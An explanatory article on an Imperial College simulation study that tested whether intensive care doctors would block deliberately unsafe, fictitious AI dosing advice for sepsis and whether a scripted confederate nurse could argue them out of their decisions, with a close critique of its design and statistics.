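# Nurse challenge scripts: testing whether intensive care staff defer to incorrect AI advice

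## What a nurse challenge script is and what it tests

A nurse challenge script is a short set of prepared arguments that researchers use to test whether a doctor will stick to a decision about an artificial intelligence (AI) system's advice when a colleague objects. The test takes place in a mock intensive care unit. In one possible exchange, a mannequin stands in for an 84-year-old woman whose urinary infection has spread to her blood and whose blood pressure is 84 over 50. A screen near the bed recommends noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, at 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, more than eight times the dose in the safe version of the same case. The doctor says she would stop the drug if it were about to be given automatically at that dose. The nurse beside the bed then asks, "How protected or vulnerable would we be?" if the treatment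 goes badly and the family learns that the staff overruled the AI.

The nurse is a member of the research team and asks one of a fixed set of questions. An appendix to *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), a preprint on an experiment with 38 intensive care doctors at Imperial College London, lists the full set. The peer-reviewed account, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), describes the script as a test of whether another person can sway clinicians from their first decision, possibly towards an unsafe treatment.

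The nurse challenges the doctor's decision only after the doctor has stated it. The nurse argues for the AI if the doctor would block the dangerous dose, and against the AI if the doctor would let it through. Because the nurse objects either way, the doctor can't tell from the objection alone who is right. Each set of arguments is worded the same for every doctor, which keeps the pressure roughly comparable.

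### Who decides what at the bedside

In an intensive care unit, doctors choose the treatment, and nurses stay with the patient, keep the treatment running and watch its effect. *Monitoring, management, and outcome of hypotension in Intensive Care Unit patients* (van der Ven, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 928 intensive care doctors and 269 nurses, just over half of them in Europe. Of the respondents, 75.4% said nurses are in charge of monitoring changes in blood pressure, and 80.9% said doctors are in charge of treating low blood pressure.

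The division is less clear with vasopressors, the class of drugs that includes noradrenaline. The doctor usually sets a target for the mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. The nurse then titrates the infusion, which means turning it up or down to keep the patient near that target. Under UW Health's *Intensive Care Adult Vasoactive Continuous Infusion Titration*, a protocol from a hospital system in Wisconsin, a doctor orders the drug with a starting dose and a measurable target, and any registered nurse in an adult intensive care unit may then adjust the rate within set limits.

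How much freedom the nurse has depends on the country and the hospital. *Nurse autonomy in the management of vasoactive drugs* (Nor, de Rosso and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications. Five described nurses who titrate on their own clinical judgement towards a target that doctors have prescribed. Two, both technical opinions from regional nursing councils in Brazil, allow a nurse to change the dose only after a doctor has assessed the patient and given guidance. Nurses quoted in *Exploring Nurses' Experiences of Autonomy in Intensive Care Units* say they raise and lower Levophed, a brand of noradrenaline, without waiting for an order. Units often lack written rules. Only 29.4% of respondents to van der Ven and colleagues' survey said their unit had a protocol for low blood pressure. Where rules exist, nurses may find them too strict. In a survey of 781 critical care nurses, summarised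 by the US government's patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet, 80% thought that titration standards delayed care and 68% reported suboptimal care as a result.

It is normal for a nurse to question a dose of noradrenaline, and a doctor has good reason to listen. The form of the order in the Imperial set-up is less usual. The nurse asks the doctor for an exact rate of fluid and of noradrenaline for the next hour, and many participants said at the briefing that they do not normally prescribe this way. Festor and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2025 paper, but reply that AI tools of this type recommend doses directly, so doctors who use them will face the decision in this form.

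That answer is fair for the doctor's task, but it leaves out a safeguard. A real nurse with a pressure target would probably see the effect of a gross overdose on the monitor within minutes and turn the pump down. In the simulation, the doctor's decision is the last check.

### Why the right dose is open to argument

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis can progress to septic shock, in which intravenous fluids alone no longer keep blood pressure up and the patient also needs a vasopressor. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 article on accountability and safety, more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and the proper balance between fluids and vasopressors is still debated.

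Too little or too much of either treatment harms the patient. With too little vasopressor, blood pressure falls and the brain and other organs don't get enough blood. *Hypotension in ICU Patients Receiving Vasopressor Therapy* explains that too much makes the heart work harder than it needs to, may disturb its rhythm, and can tighten the vessels so far that blood no longer reaches the tissues properly. Too little fluid leaves the circulation underfilled, and too much can end up in the lungs. The patient's condition also keeps changing, so a vasopressor dose that suited the last hour may not suit the next.

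Between the extremes, the guidelines allow a wide range of doses. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international panel of 69 people, suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, about two litres for a person of 70 kilograms, and rates the certainty of the evidence as low. For patients whose organs are still short of blood after that, it suggests either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital, again with low certainty. Its advice on blood pressure is firmer. It recommends an initial target of 65 millimetres of mercury, based on evidence of moderate certainty, with a slightly lower range for patients aged 65 or over, but the dose needed to stay near the target depends on the patient.

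Two of the Imperial cases show how much a safe dose depends on the patient. For a man of 50 who is early in his treatment for pneumonia and has had little fluid so far, the researchers' safe recommendation is 900 millilitres an hour. For a woman of 33 with infected, leaking heart valves and fluid already gathering in her lungs, it is 30. Her unsafe recommendation is 278 millilitres an hour, together with a high dose of noradrenaline. That fluid rate is about nine times what the researchers thought safe for her, but less than a third of what they thought safe for him. The doctor has to know the patient to see that a recommendation is dangerous, because none of the figures is absurd in itself. Festor and colleagues also report that participants given identical information chose widely varying doses before seeing any AI advice.

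Because there is no agreed best dose, researchers cannot mark a doctor's choice right or wrong against one, so they built the unsafe recommendations from extreme under- and overdoses that most clinicians would reject. The uncertainty also gives the nurse room to challenge the doctor, who has no textbook number to point to.

A gap between the AI's dose and the doctor's does not prove that the AI is wrong. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the AI Clinician, a system from Imperial that learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients to suggest doses of fluid and noradrenaline. Such a system can improve on current practice only by sometimes recommending doses that doctors would not have chosen. Festor and colleagues use the term "mysterious oracle dilemma" for the problem that advice which is better on average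 may still be harmful in a given case, and may come without an explanation. The recommendations in their experiment came from the researchers, not from a working system. An argument for trusting the AI can therefore be reasonable in general, but it is wrong in a challenged case because the dose is dangerous.

### The terms

Deference means following advice from a machine or a person without checking it, or against one's own judgement. For example, a doctor might settle on 0.1 micrograms of noradrenaline but order 0.75 because the machine's screen shows 0.75, or a junior doctor might drop a plan because the consultant prefers another. Deferring is not necessarily a mistake, since the adviser may know more.

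Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. For example, a doctor might read a recommended fluid rate, find it plausible and prescribe it without going back to the handover note, which records the leaking heart valves. Deference is a behaviour, and automation bias is one of several possible causes. A doctor might check everything, remain convinced that the AI is wrong, and still defer for fear of a lawsuit. The nurse's question about the family plays on that fear, so it could lead even a doctor with no particular faith in machines to defer.

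Speaking up means voicing a doubt or an objection to a colleague, often a senior one, to protect a patient. Scientific American reported that a nurse named Hart refused when the nurse in charge of the shift told him to give a patient fluids because the hospital's AI system had raised a sepsis alert. A doctor who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

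A confederate is a member of the research or teaching team who plays a colleague and follows a script. *Sample Cue Card for Confederate*, from London Health Sciences Centre, a Canadian hospital, describes one such part for an exercise in which trainee doctors lead the response to a cardiac arrest. The confederate plays an inexperienced nurse who is nervous, worried about her other patients, and barely knows this one because she is covering a colleague's break. The card gives her answers to questions about the patient's history. The Imperial nurse likewise gives standard answers to questions, but the challenge script also requires her to start an argument and try to win it.

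High-fidelity simulation is a rehearsal in a realistic room, with a mannequin and people playing roles. The Imperial doctors could feel the mannequin's pulses and listen to its chest, read a paper chart, and watch a bedside monitor with working alarms. The usual alternative is a vignette study, in which the participant reads a written case, often online, with nobody in the room to disagree. Researchers can recruit far more easily for vignettes because doctors don't have to travel. Even a high-fidelity simulation cannot fully reproduce the time pressure and competing demands of a real unit.

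### Two things called a script

Hospitals also use the word "script" in a different sense, for the set phrases that many of them train staff to use when objecting to a superior. A well-known example is CUS, in which the speaker says first that she is "concerned", then that she is "uncomfortable", and finally that this is a "safety" issue. It comes from TeamSTEPPS, a US teamwork training programme. The Minnesota Hospital Association's *Practicing Using CUS Instructions* describes an exercise in which operating-room staff form groups of six to eight and act out scripted situations from real life, so that each person can practise the phrases and coach the others.

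In that exercise everybody knows about the script, and speaking the lines is meant to make it easier for the speaker to object the next time a patient is at risk. Separate experiments test whether such training works. In a challenge test, an actor speaks the lines and the researchers study the listener, who does not know that the objections are fixed in advance. When the doctor has rightly rejected a dangerous dose, the nurse argues for giving it, which is the opposite of what speaking up is for. The lines resemble what a well-trained nurse might say only when the doctor has accepted the dangerous dose and the nurse argues against it. Even then, the researchers are measuring the doctor's response.

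### What the test observes

In a challenged trial, the doctor first says whether he or she would stop the AI recommendation if it were about to go to the patient automatically. The nurse then makes up to three attempts to change that answer, and the researchers record whether it changes. Festor and colleagues asked separately, beforehand, how far the doctor agreed with the AI, since a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous enough to block. The test therefore measures whether a doctor keeps to a stated decision about AI advice under pressure from a colleague, though the pump that would deliver the dose is hypothetical.

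If a doctor gives way, her changed answer doesn't show why, because the script mixes several appeals. She may have come to trust the AI more, deferred to the nurse, or worried about a complaint.

The test can't show whether real nurses defer to AI, because one researcher played the nurse in every session. It also can't show whether anyone would speak up unprompted, as Hart did, because the only person who objects has been instructed to. The scripted nurse's closest counterpart in the Scientific American story is the charge nurse, who pressed Hart to act on the machine's alert. But the charge nurse had authority over Hart, whereas a bedside nurse has none over the doctor. A doctor who holds firm in the simulation might therefore give way if a consultant made the same argument.

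## The Imperial College experiment: how the scripted challenge was run

The experiment was part of a larger project on how to assure the safety of AI systems that recommend drug doses, such as the AI Clinician. According to the University of York's project page, *Safety of the AI clinician*, the simulation was meant to test what leads doctors to trust or question such a system's suggestions. Two specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with one another, helped design the protocol. *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?*, a 2023 workshop abstract, presents the set-up as a general method for assessing the safety of a doctor and an AI working together.

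The nurse's challenge became more prominent as the project went on. The study description in Imperial College London's trial registry entry, *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, covers changes in dose and the detection of planted errors but does not mention a nurse. Festor and colleagues' 2023 preprint describes the challenge but does not list it as an objective. In the 2025 paper, it is one of two primary objectives. The script must have existed before the first session, but the challenge was not published as a main aim until after the last one. That may explain why each doctor faces the challenge only once. A single challenge per doctor is enough to show that persuasion can happen but gives little basis for estimating how often.

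### What the doctors knew beforehand

The researchers recruited practising doctors who had spent at least two months in an adult intensive care unit and had worked in one within the past six months. They paid each doctor for a session of about an hour, including 45 minutes on the cases. At the briefing, they explained that the doctor would review several adults with sepsis and prescribe fluid and noradrenaline for each patient, once before and once after seeing advice from an AI tool.

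They also said that the tool had done well in several retrospective tests, which use the records of past patients, but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively, on new patients during their treatment. This gave the doctors a reason to trust the tool and a reason to doubt it, and the nurse's script uses both. The tool did not exist. Its recommendations were invented, which ensured that every doctor given the same version of a case saw the same figures. According to the registry entry, the team planned not to mention the AI Clinician, a real Imperial system, to participants, which presumably kept their opinions of it from affecting the results.

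Before the first case, each doctor filled in a questionnaire about age, experience and attitudes to AI. The doctors rated statements including that AI would benefit the National Health Service, and that doctors who trust AI too much will not notice when it fails and patients will come to harm. Considering the second statement may have made them check recommended doses more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift, and so made them slightly more likely to reject bad advice.

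The doctor then put on eye-tracking glasses, connected by cable to a laptop in a light rucksack, and went into the simulated unit.

### Six patients and their doses

Each doctor saw six patients, as on a ward round. The AI gave safe recommendations for four and unsafe ones for two, and the nurse challenged the doctor's decision in one of the two unsafe cases. The first case was always safe, so that the doctor could get used to the room and build some trust in the AI. The researchers made most of the advice safe because doctors would soon lose confidence in a tool that was wrong half the time. With 38 doctors, this made 228 trials, of which 152 had safe advice, 38 had unsafe advice and no challenge, and 38 had unsafe advice followed by a challenge.

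The researchers wrote a safe and an unsafe version of the advice for every patient and varied which version each doctor saw. A difference in how doctors reacted to safe and unsafe advice therefore does not simply reflect some patients being harder than others. The researchers fixed the order of the cases in advance, using a pseudo-random plan with no obvious pattern, so that after the first case a doctor could not predict when unsafe advice would come.

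The table gives fluid in millilitres per hour and noradrenaline in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| Patient | Safe advice: fluid, noradrenaline | Unsafe advice: fluid, noradrenaline | Why the unsafe advice is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 50, pneumonia | 900, 0 | 40, 0 | Treatment for shock all but stops soon after it has begun |
| Woman, 84, urinary infection | 70, 0.09 | 5, 0.75 | She probably needs only a small dose of noradrenaline |
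| Woman, 42, new infection after eight days in the unit with COVID-19 | 50, 0.04 | 100, 0.54 | She shows no clear sign of severe shock |
| Man, 63, perforated colon | 236, 0.38 | 20, 0 | He already depends on noradrenaline |
| Woman, 33, infected heart valves | 30, 0.02 | 278, 0.47 | Both treatments would push more fluid into her lungs |
| Man, 29, infection destroying the tissue under his skin | 0, 0.19 | 377, 0.02 | His noradrenaline drops suddenly while his need for it is rising |

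Three of the unsafe recommendations give far too much noradrenaline, and the other three withhold treatment that the patient needs. Some are easier to spot than others. For the man with pneumonia, the safe and unsafe versions both set noradrenaline at zero and differ only in the fluid rate, so a doctor who checked only the more powerful drug would miss the danger.

The doctors could decide only about these two treatments, not about antibiotics or sedation, and they made one decision per patient instead of watching the response and adjusting. These limits left out the most important step for some patients, such as a heart specialist's opinion for the woman with infected valves, or the scan and operation that the 29-year-old man was waiting for.

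### One trial from start to finish

Suppose a doctor's challenged case is the 63-year-old man with the perforated colon. She first reads the handover note. Surgeons operated on him eight hours ago. He normally has high blood pressure, and an ultrasound scan suggests his heart may be pumping a little weakly. He is receiving noradrenaline at 0.34, up from a peak of 0.21 during the operation. Over the past 12 hours he has taken in 6.5 litres more fluid than he has lost, yet he has passed only 15 millilitres of urine in the last three hours. His blood lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, is 5.8, well above normal.

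The mannequin has a breathing tube and doesn't speak. Its chest sounds clear, its pulses are full, and the monitor shows a heart rate of 123 and a blood pressure of 100 over 70. Nobody hurries the doctor. The researchers had allowed seven minutes per case after early practice runs. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 5.4 minutes among the 19 doctors whose eye movements the researchers could record.

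The nurse now asks for the two doses for the coming hour. The doctor might choose 200 millilitres of fluid and 0.36 of noradrenaline. The doctor also rates her confidence from 1 to 10 and says whether she would like a senior doctor to support the decision. Senior doctors can ask for a second opinion instead.

Asking for help is a normal response to uncertainty in this setting. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed doctors and nurses at three London hospitals about the AI Clinician. A junior doctor said that on a night shift they would follow the system only when its advice was sensible and matched their own view, and would still prefer a colleague's opinion. Without the question about senior help, doctors like this one could only have answered yes or no. The Imperial researchers asked the question before the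 AI advice appeared and again afterwards, to see whether the advice itself made doctors want help.

Only after the first set of answers does the doctor see the AI's recommendation, on a large television beside the bed. For this patient the unsafe version is 20 millilitres of fluid and no noradrenaline at all. Four explanations appear with it:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose is than the alternatives, by the system's own estimate of long-term benefit
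- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death if the dose changes
- the five pieces of patient data that contributed most to the recommendation
- the three past cases that most influenced the system during its training

The explanations were fictitious, like the doses, but the researchers modelled them on types that real systems can produce. Nagendran and colleagues moved the explanations around the screen between trials, in case doctors look at one corner more than the others. They also used identical explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, because varying them would have added explanation quality as another factor and required many more groups of doctors. As a result, a doctor could not tell from the explanations alone which version she was seeing and had to compare the doses with the patient.

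She rates her agreement with the AI on a five-point scale, from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". She then prescribes again and can keep or change her doses. She gives a new confidence rating and says again whether she wants help. The last standard question is whether she would stop the AI's recommendation if it were about to go to the patient automatically.

The trial ends with the participant's answer in five of her six cases. In the other case, the nurse objects and has up to three attempts to change the participant's mind. A second researcher sits out of the participant's sight and writes down all her replies.

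### How far the AI moves the dose

Because the doctor prescribes twice, the researchers can calculate how far the AI's advice drew her towards its own dose. They used a formula from earlier work by Yaniv and colleagues:

AI influence score = (final dose − initial dose) / (AI's dose − initial dose)

If a doctor first chooses a noradrenaline dose of 0.10, the AI recommends 0.50 and the doctor settles on 0.18, she has moved 0.08 of the 0.40 between her first dose and the AI's, so her score is 0.2. A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts the AI's dose scores 1. In principle, the score can also fall below 0 if the doctor moves away from the AI's dose, or rise above 1 if she overshoots it. The score is undefined when the first dose already equals the AI's, because there is no gap between the two doses.

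The score is a proportion, so it is a poor guide to danger. A doctor who changes a dose from 0.08 to 0.09 because the AI recommends 0.09 scores 1, although the change hardly matters to the patient. A doctor who goes from 0.10 to 0.18 when the AI recommends 0.75 scores only about 0.12, although the dose has changed by eight times as much. Extreme advice therefore tends to produce low scores, even when it shifts the prescription by a worrying amount. Readers need to consider the size of the dose change as well as the score.

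Nagendran and colleagues repeated their analysis with a simpler measure, the distance between the doctor's final dose and the AI's. In the example with a final dose of 0.18 and advice of 0.50, that distance is 0.32. This measure can always be calculated, but it ignores the doctor's initial dose, so a doctor who chose the AI's dose before seeing the screen would appear to have followed the advice completely.

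Both measures cover only the AI's effect, since the doctor prescribes her second dose before the nurse argues with her. The published protocol includes no third prescription after the challenge. In the abstract of the 2025 paper, Festor and colleagues describe the nurse as persuading doctors to change their dose, but in the methods and results they describe a change in doctors' answers about whether to stop the AI. A doctor who gives way to the nurse has withdrawn her objection to an automatic dose, but she has not necessarily decided to prescribe it herself.

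### Disagreeing with the AI and stopping it

The briefing explained to each doctor how the agreement rating differs from the question about stopping. The case of the 42-year-old woman shows why the researchers wanted both. The AI's safe recommendation for her is 0.04 of noradrenaline. A doctor who would rather give 0.08 disagrees with the AI, but might let 0.04 run and see how she responds. The same doctor would probably want to block the unsafe recommendation of 0.54 at once.

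The question about stopping also changes the AI's role. Until then, the tool gives advice and the patient gets only what the doctor prescribes. For this question, the doctor has to imagine a machine that delivers the dose unless somebody intervenes. This tests the doctor as a safeguard more directly, but it assumes a more independent machine than the one in the rest of the trial.

The simulation may also make stopping the AI's treatment too easy. On a busy ward, stepping in takes time and attention, and the doctor has to choose another treatment. In the simulation, she has already named her own dose and has nothing else to attend to. A cautious doctor may say with no effort that she would stop a recommendation she only mildly doubts, and the nurse then has to argue her out of that answer.

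### What the nurse argues

The script has three themes: the data behind the AI, the value of new technology and the legal risk. Festor and colleagues wrote two versions of each, and the doctor's answer about stopping determines which version she hears.

If the doctor would stop the dangerous dose, the nurse points out that the AI has seen thousands more patients than the two of them, and asks whether the doctor is really sure about overriding it. The nurse may also ask why the hospital has new technology if the staff don't make the most of it for their patients. The legal argument is about a family learning that the staff went against the AI.

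If the doctor would let the dose through, the nurse asks how anyone knows that the AI has seen a patient like this one, and whether the doctor is sure about allowing it. In this version, the argument about technology is that the staff may not understand how the AI was designed or made, and the family learns that the staff followed a computer's suggestion instead of their own judgement.

The two legal arguments mirror each other almost exactly, and they could make either decision feel risky. The arguments about data are also well matched, since a system can be trained on data from thousands of patients that includes few like the man being treated. The arguments about technology are less evenly matched. The nurse argues either that staff have a duty to use what the hospital has bought or that they don't know how it works, and a doctor may find one of these more persuasive than the other.

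None of the six arguments includes a dose, a blood pressure or any other detail about the patient. The same script therefore works for all six cases, and the nurse cannot give the answer away by reminding the doctor of a fact the doctor has overlooked. A doctor who changes her mind does so without learning anything new about the patient.

But real nurses don't argue only like this. Three of the people Micocci and colleagues interviewed were nurses, and they judged the AI Clinician's advice against the details of a patient with sepsis. One objected to extra fluid because the patient was passing too little urine and might become overloaded. Another wanted to reduce the fluid because the blood pressure had already reached its target. The third would start with the AI's recommendation but could not see why it kept a minimum dose of vasopressor running after that point.

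A plausible but mistaken clinical argument for the same dose could be harder to resist than anything in the script. The man with the perforated colon has a blood pressure of 100 over 70, a mean of about 80, which is comfortably above the usual target of 65. A nurse could reasonably say that he no longer needs so much noradrenaline. The doctor would then have to explain that the drug is holding his pressure up, that his kidneys are failing despite it, and that a man who normally has high blood pressure may need a higher target. The Imperial script tests whether doctors can withstand general arguments about AI, but not whether they can withstand a clinical argument like this one, which is probably more worrying for patients.

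Because the design is two-way, the results also have to give the direction of changed answers as well as their number. A doctor makes the patient less safe if she drops her objection to a dangerous dose, but safer if she withdraws her approval of one.

The researchers also cannot choose how many doctors hear each version, because the version depends on the doctor's decision. Most doctors said they would stop the unsafe advice, so the nurse mostly had to argue for the AI. The few who heard the warnings had just accepted a dangerous dose, and they may differ from the others in experience, confidence or attention. If they changed their minds more or less often, the doctors could be the reason as much as the arguments. A fair comparison would require assigning the versions at random, but then some nurses would be urging doctors to do what they had already decided to do.

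At the end of the study, the researchers told all the participants that the AI's recommendations had been made up, so that the two dangerous doses suggested by a fictitious system would not affect their view of real AI systems.

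## What the 38 doctors did, and how much their answers can show

Most of the doctors had rejected the dangerous doses before the nurse began to argue. Festor and colleagues (2025) report that doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes cases where a doctor would have allowed the unsafe dose but asked for a senior doctor's view or a second opinion.

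The 83% has to be read alongside the 29%, because a doctor who blocked everything would catch every dangerous dose. The gap of more than 50 percentage points shows that the doctors could distinguish the two kinds of advice. The researchers ran their statistical test as if every decision were independent, but each doctor made six, and a cautious doctor is probably cautious in all of them. Allowing for this would widen the margins of error, but the gap is too large to disappear.

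In about 44 of the 152 safe cases (29%), doctors would have blocked a dose that the researchers thought reasonable. This does the patient no harm if the doctor's own dose is just as good, but doctors who block safe advice this often would lose part of any improvement that such a tool could bring.

The abstract of the 2025 paper compares 92% with 29%, which makes the doctors look more discriminating than they were, because only the 92% includes requests for help. Both figures are shares of decisions, although the abstract presents them as shares of clinicians.

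### The 76 decisions on unsafe advice

Festor and colleagues give percentages for junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, and for seniors. There were 17 juniors and 21 seniors, and each doctor made two decisions about unsafe advice. Only one set of whole numbers comes close to the published percentages:

| Decision on the unsafe recommendation | Juniors (34 decisions) | Seniors (42 decisions) | All (76 decisions) |
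|---|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 27 | 35 | 62 |
| Would let it through, but asked for help | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Would let it through and did not ask for help | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The 62 decisions to stop are 81.6% of the total, not 83%, which would require 63. The one-decision difference doesn't affect the conclusion, but it shows how small the numbers are. The 8% of dangerous doses that got past both safeguards amounts to six decisions.

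Some of the 14 decisions to let a dose through may reflect honest disagreement about which doses are dangerous. When the researchers tested the cases on colleagues beforehand, the colleagues agreed with the "safe" and "unsafe" labels 93% of the time, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*.

The experiment offers no evidence that seniors were better than juniors at rejecting dangerous advice. Juniors would have stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 83%. A standard two-sided test on the counts in the table gives a p-value of about 0.66, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups were really alike. The published p-value is 0.11, which might suggest a real difference that a larger study could confirm.

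### What asking for help adds

Doctors asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing any AI advice, in 57% after unsafe advice, and in 36% after safe advice. Unsafe advice therefore made some doctors less willing to decide alone, which is useful even when they can't say exactly what is wrong.

Doctors who missed the danger were no more likely to ask for help than doctors who spotted it. The 57% corresponds to 43 requests. Eight came from the 14 decisions to let the dose through, and the other 35 must have come from the 62 decisions to stop it, so the rates were almost the same, at 57% and 56%. Escalation still helped, because roughly half of the missed doses would have received a second look, but doctors seem to have asked for help out of general habit rather than because they had noticed a particular danger.

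The figure of 92% also assumes that a senior doctor would reject all eight escalated doses. Festor and colleagues say that a senior opinion would most likely lead to rejection, but nobody played the senior doctor in the experiment. Its only evidence on senior judgement is that the seniors who took part stopped about five in six unsafe recommendations themselves. If they did equally well when a colleague called them, they would catch about seven of the eight escalated doses, and the total would be 90%. They might do better if they heard that a colleague was worried, or worse if they heard about the case by telephone at night.

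A fair comparison would also count requests for help in the safe cases, but the paper doesn't give that combined figure. If requests for help were as unrelated to stopping in the safe cases as they were in the unsafe ones, doctors would have stopped or escalated about 55% of the safe recommendations, compared with 92% of the unsafe ones.

Juniors asked for help in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. The 2023 preprint gave 65% and 25%, which fit the overall number of requests after the advice better than the later figures do. In both versions, juniors made up for any weakness in spotting danger by involving somebody else. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for juniors only when they have access to senior advice. The table gives reason to consider seniors too, since they gave four of the six doses that got past both safeguards. These numbers are too small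 to show that seniors are the greater risk, but a safeguard that relies on doctors asking for help will protect patients less when their doctors seldom ask.

### How far the advice moved the doctors' own doses

A doctor can refuse to allow the AI's dose and still prescribe something closer to it. Doctors changed at least one of their two doses in 105 of the 228 trials (46%). Festor and colleagues report that the average shift was 80 millilitres an hour of fluid and 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute of noradrenaline after safe advice, and 40 millilitres and 0.08 micrograms after unsafe advice.

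The average shift of 0.08 deserves more attention than it has received, because it is nearly as large as the researchers' entire safe dose of 0.09 for the 84-year-old woman with the urinary infection. It can come from many moderate changes or a few large ones, and we can't tell which from the mean alone. The AI influence score didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but it is a poor guide to danger when the advice is extreme.

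The doctors whose doses changed most also tended to ask for help. In the 84-year-old woman's case, unsafe advice clearly shifted the noradrenaline doses of the group as a whole, but the shift was not apparent among doctors who had not asked for a senior or second opinion. Some of the changed doses may therefore have been provisional, because the doctor wanted someone else to check them before treatment began.

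Nothing else the researchers measured predicted which doctors would make mistakes. Doctors whose initial dose was far from their colleagues' average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice. Earlier experience with AI, which 21% of the doctors had through research, had no detectable effect on the main outcomes.

### Where half of them looked

The eye-tracking results come from 19 of the same 38 doctors, so they add detail about part of the experiment but are not independent confirmation of it.

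The 19 doctors with eye data include 13 of the 17 juniors but only six of the 21 seniors, so the gaze findings mainly describe junior doctors. Festor and colleagues write that they found no evidence of bias from the lost data, but chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than one time in a hundred.

The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one place. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that, after the recommendation appeared, doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The doctors noticed that something was unusual, which fits their requests for help.

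The doctors fixated on an explanation an average of 94 times when the AI's advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers calculated afterwards that they had too few doctors to detect such a difference reliably, so the result does not show that attention to explanations stayed the same. Even a clear result would be little evidence of whether good explanations protect patients, because both versions of a case had the same explanations.

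The doctors also didn't return significantly more often to the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the doctors made no visible attempt to work out why the AI might be wrong. More charitably, the doctors may not have needed to look again, because they had examined the patient a few minutes earlier and had already named their own doses. A doctor who had chosen 0.09 could reject a suggestion of 0.75 from memory.

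Doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's recommendation and explanations, compared with 12 times for the clinical sources. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so doctors who looked at the AI screen for a long time may not have been reading it carefully. After the experiment, doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average. Their ratings of the individual types of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at them, so asking doctors which information helped them is evidently a poor way to find out what they used.

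### Two doctors changed their answer

In 36 of the 38 challenged trials, the doctor's answer about stopping the AI did not change after the nurse's arguments. The other two doctors, both junior, first said they would stop the unsafe recommendation, then agreed to let it through.

Festor and colleagues (2025) do not identify which argument persuaded either of the two doctors who changed their decisions, or describe how the other doctors defended theirs. This makes it hard to judge their suggestion that a short briefing on the technology's benefits, its limitations and the legal position could have prevented both changes. The suggestion is plausible if the two doctors gave way because they had no answer to the nurse's points. A doctor who knows that the AI learned from thousands of patients can reply that this does not make a noradrenaline dose of 0.54 safe for a woman with no clear sign of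 severe shock.

But the nurse could also challenge an answer up to three times. When a colleague keeps questioning an answer, people may start to think it is wrong, whatever the colleague's reasons. A briefing about the law would do little for a doctor who gave way because the nurse persisted. One of the two might also have changed her mind on reflection, without being challenged. The study can't rule this out, because no doctor answered the same question twice without a challenge in between.

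The paper gives the share of doctors who held their decision as 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 87% to 103%. A confidence interval is meant to give a plausible range for the true rate, and no more than 100% of doctors can hold firm. The impossible figure comes from the formula, known as the Wald interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors:

standard error = √(0.947 × 0.053 / 38) ≈ 0.036

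Rounding this to 4 percentage points and doubling it gives 95% plus or minus 8 percentage points. The method works well when the sample is large and the rate is near 50%. Here only two doctors changed their answer, and the range extends past 100%, to 103%.

The Wilson interval avoids the problem. For an observed share p in a sample of n, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

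Two of the 38 doctors switched their decision after hearing the nurse's script, which suggests a true rate between about 1.5% and 17%. The two ends of that range would mean very different things for a hospital. Festor and colleagues accept that the sample shows such influence exists but is too small to estimate how common it is.

The same caution applies to seniority. If seniority made no difference and two of the 38 doctors switched at random, both would be juniors with a probability of:

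(17/38) × (16/37) ≈ 0.19

That is about one time in five. The Wilson interval is roughly 3% to 34% for juniors and 0% to 15% for seniors, so the ranges overlap widely. Juniors may well give way to colleagues more easily, but two doctors are too few to establish it.

### Who could have been persuaded of what

The 5% is a share of all 38 doctors, but the nurse argued for the AI's advice with some of them and against it with others. Only doctors who had first rejected the unsafe dose could switch to accepting it, so the 5% understates how often the nurse succeeded when she argued for a dangerous dose.

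The published results do not show how many of the 38 doctors had rejected the unsafe advice before they were challenged. If doctors rejected unsafe advice as often in the challenged trials as in all 76 unsafe trials, about 31 had rejected it and seven had accepted it. Two of 31 is 6.5%, with a Wilson interval from about 2% to 21%. The estimate cannot be far wrong, because doctors let an unsafe dose through only 14 times. Even if all 14 were in the challenged trials, 24 doctors would have started by rejecting the dose and the rate would be 8.3%.

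By the same estimate, about seven doctors heard the nurse's warnings. None of them changed their minds, because the only two changes in the published result were in the other direction. The 2023 preprint nonetheless concludes that interactions between people can contribute to the "appropriate rejection" of unsafe advice as well as to its adoption. That may be true on a ward, but the experiment contains no example of it. Even with none of seven doctors persuaded, the true success rate of the warnings could still be as high as about 35%.

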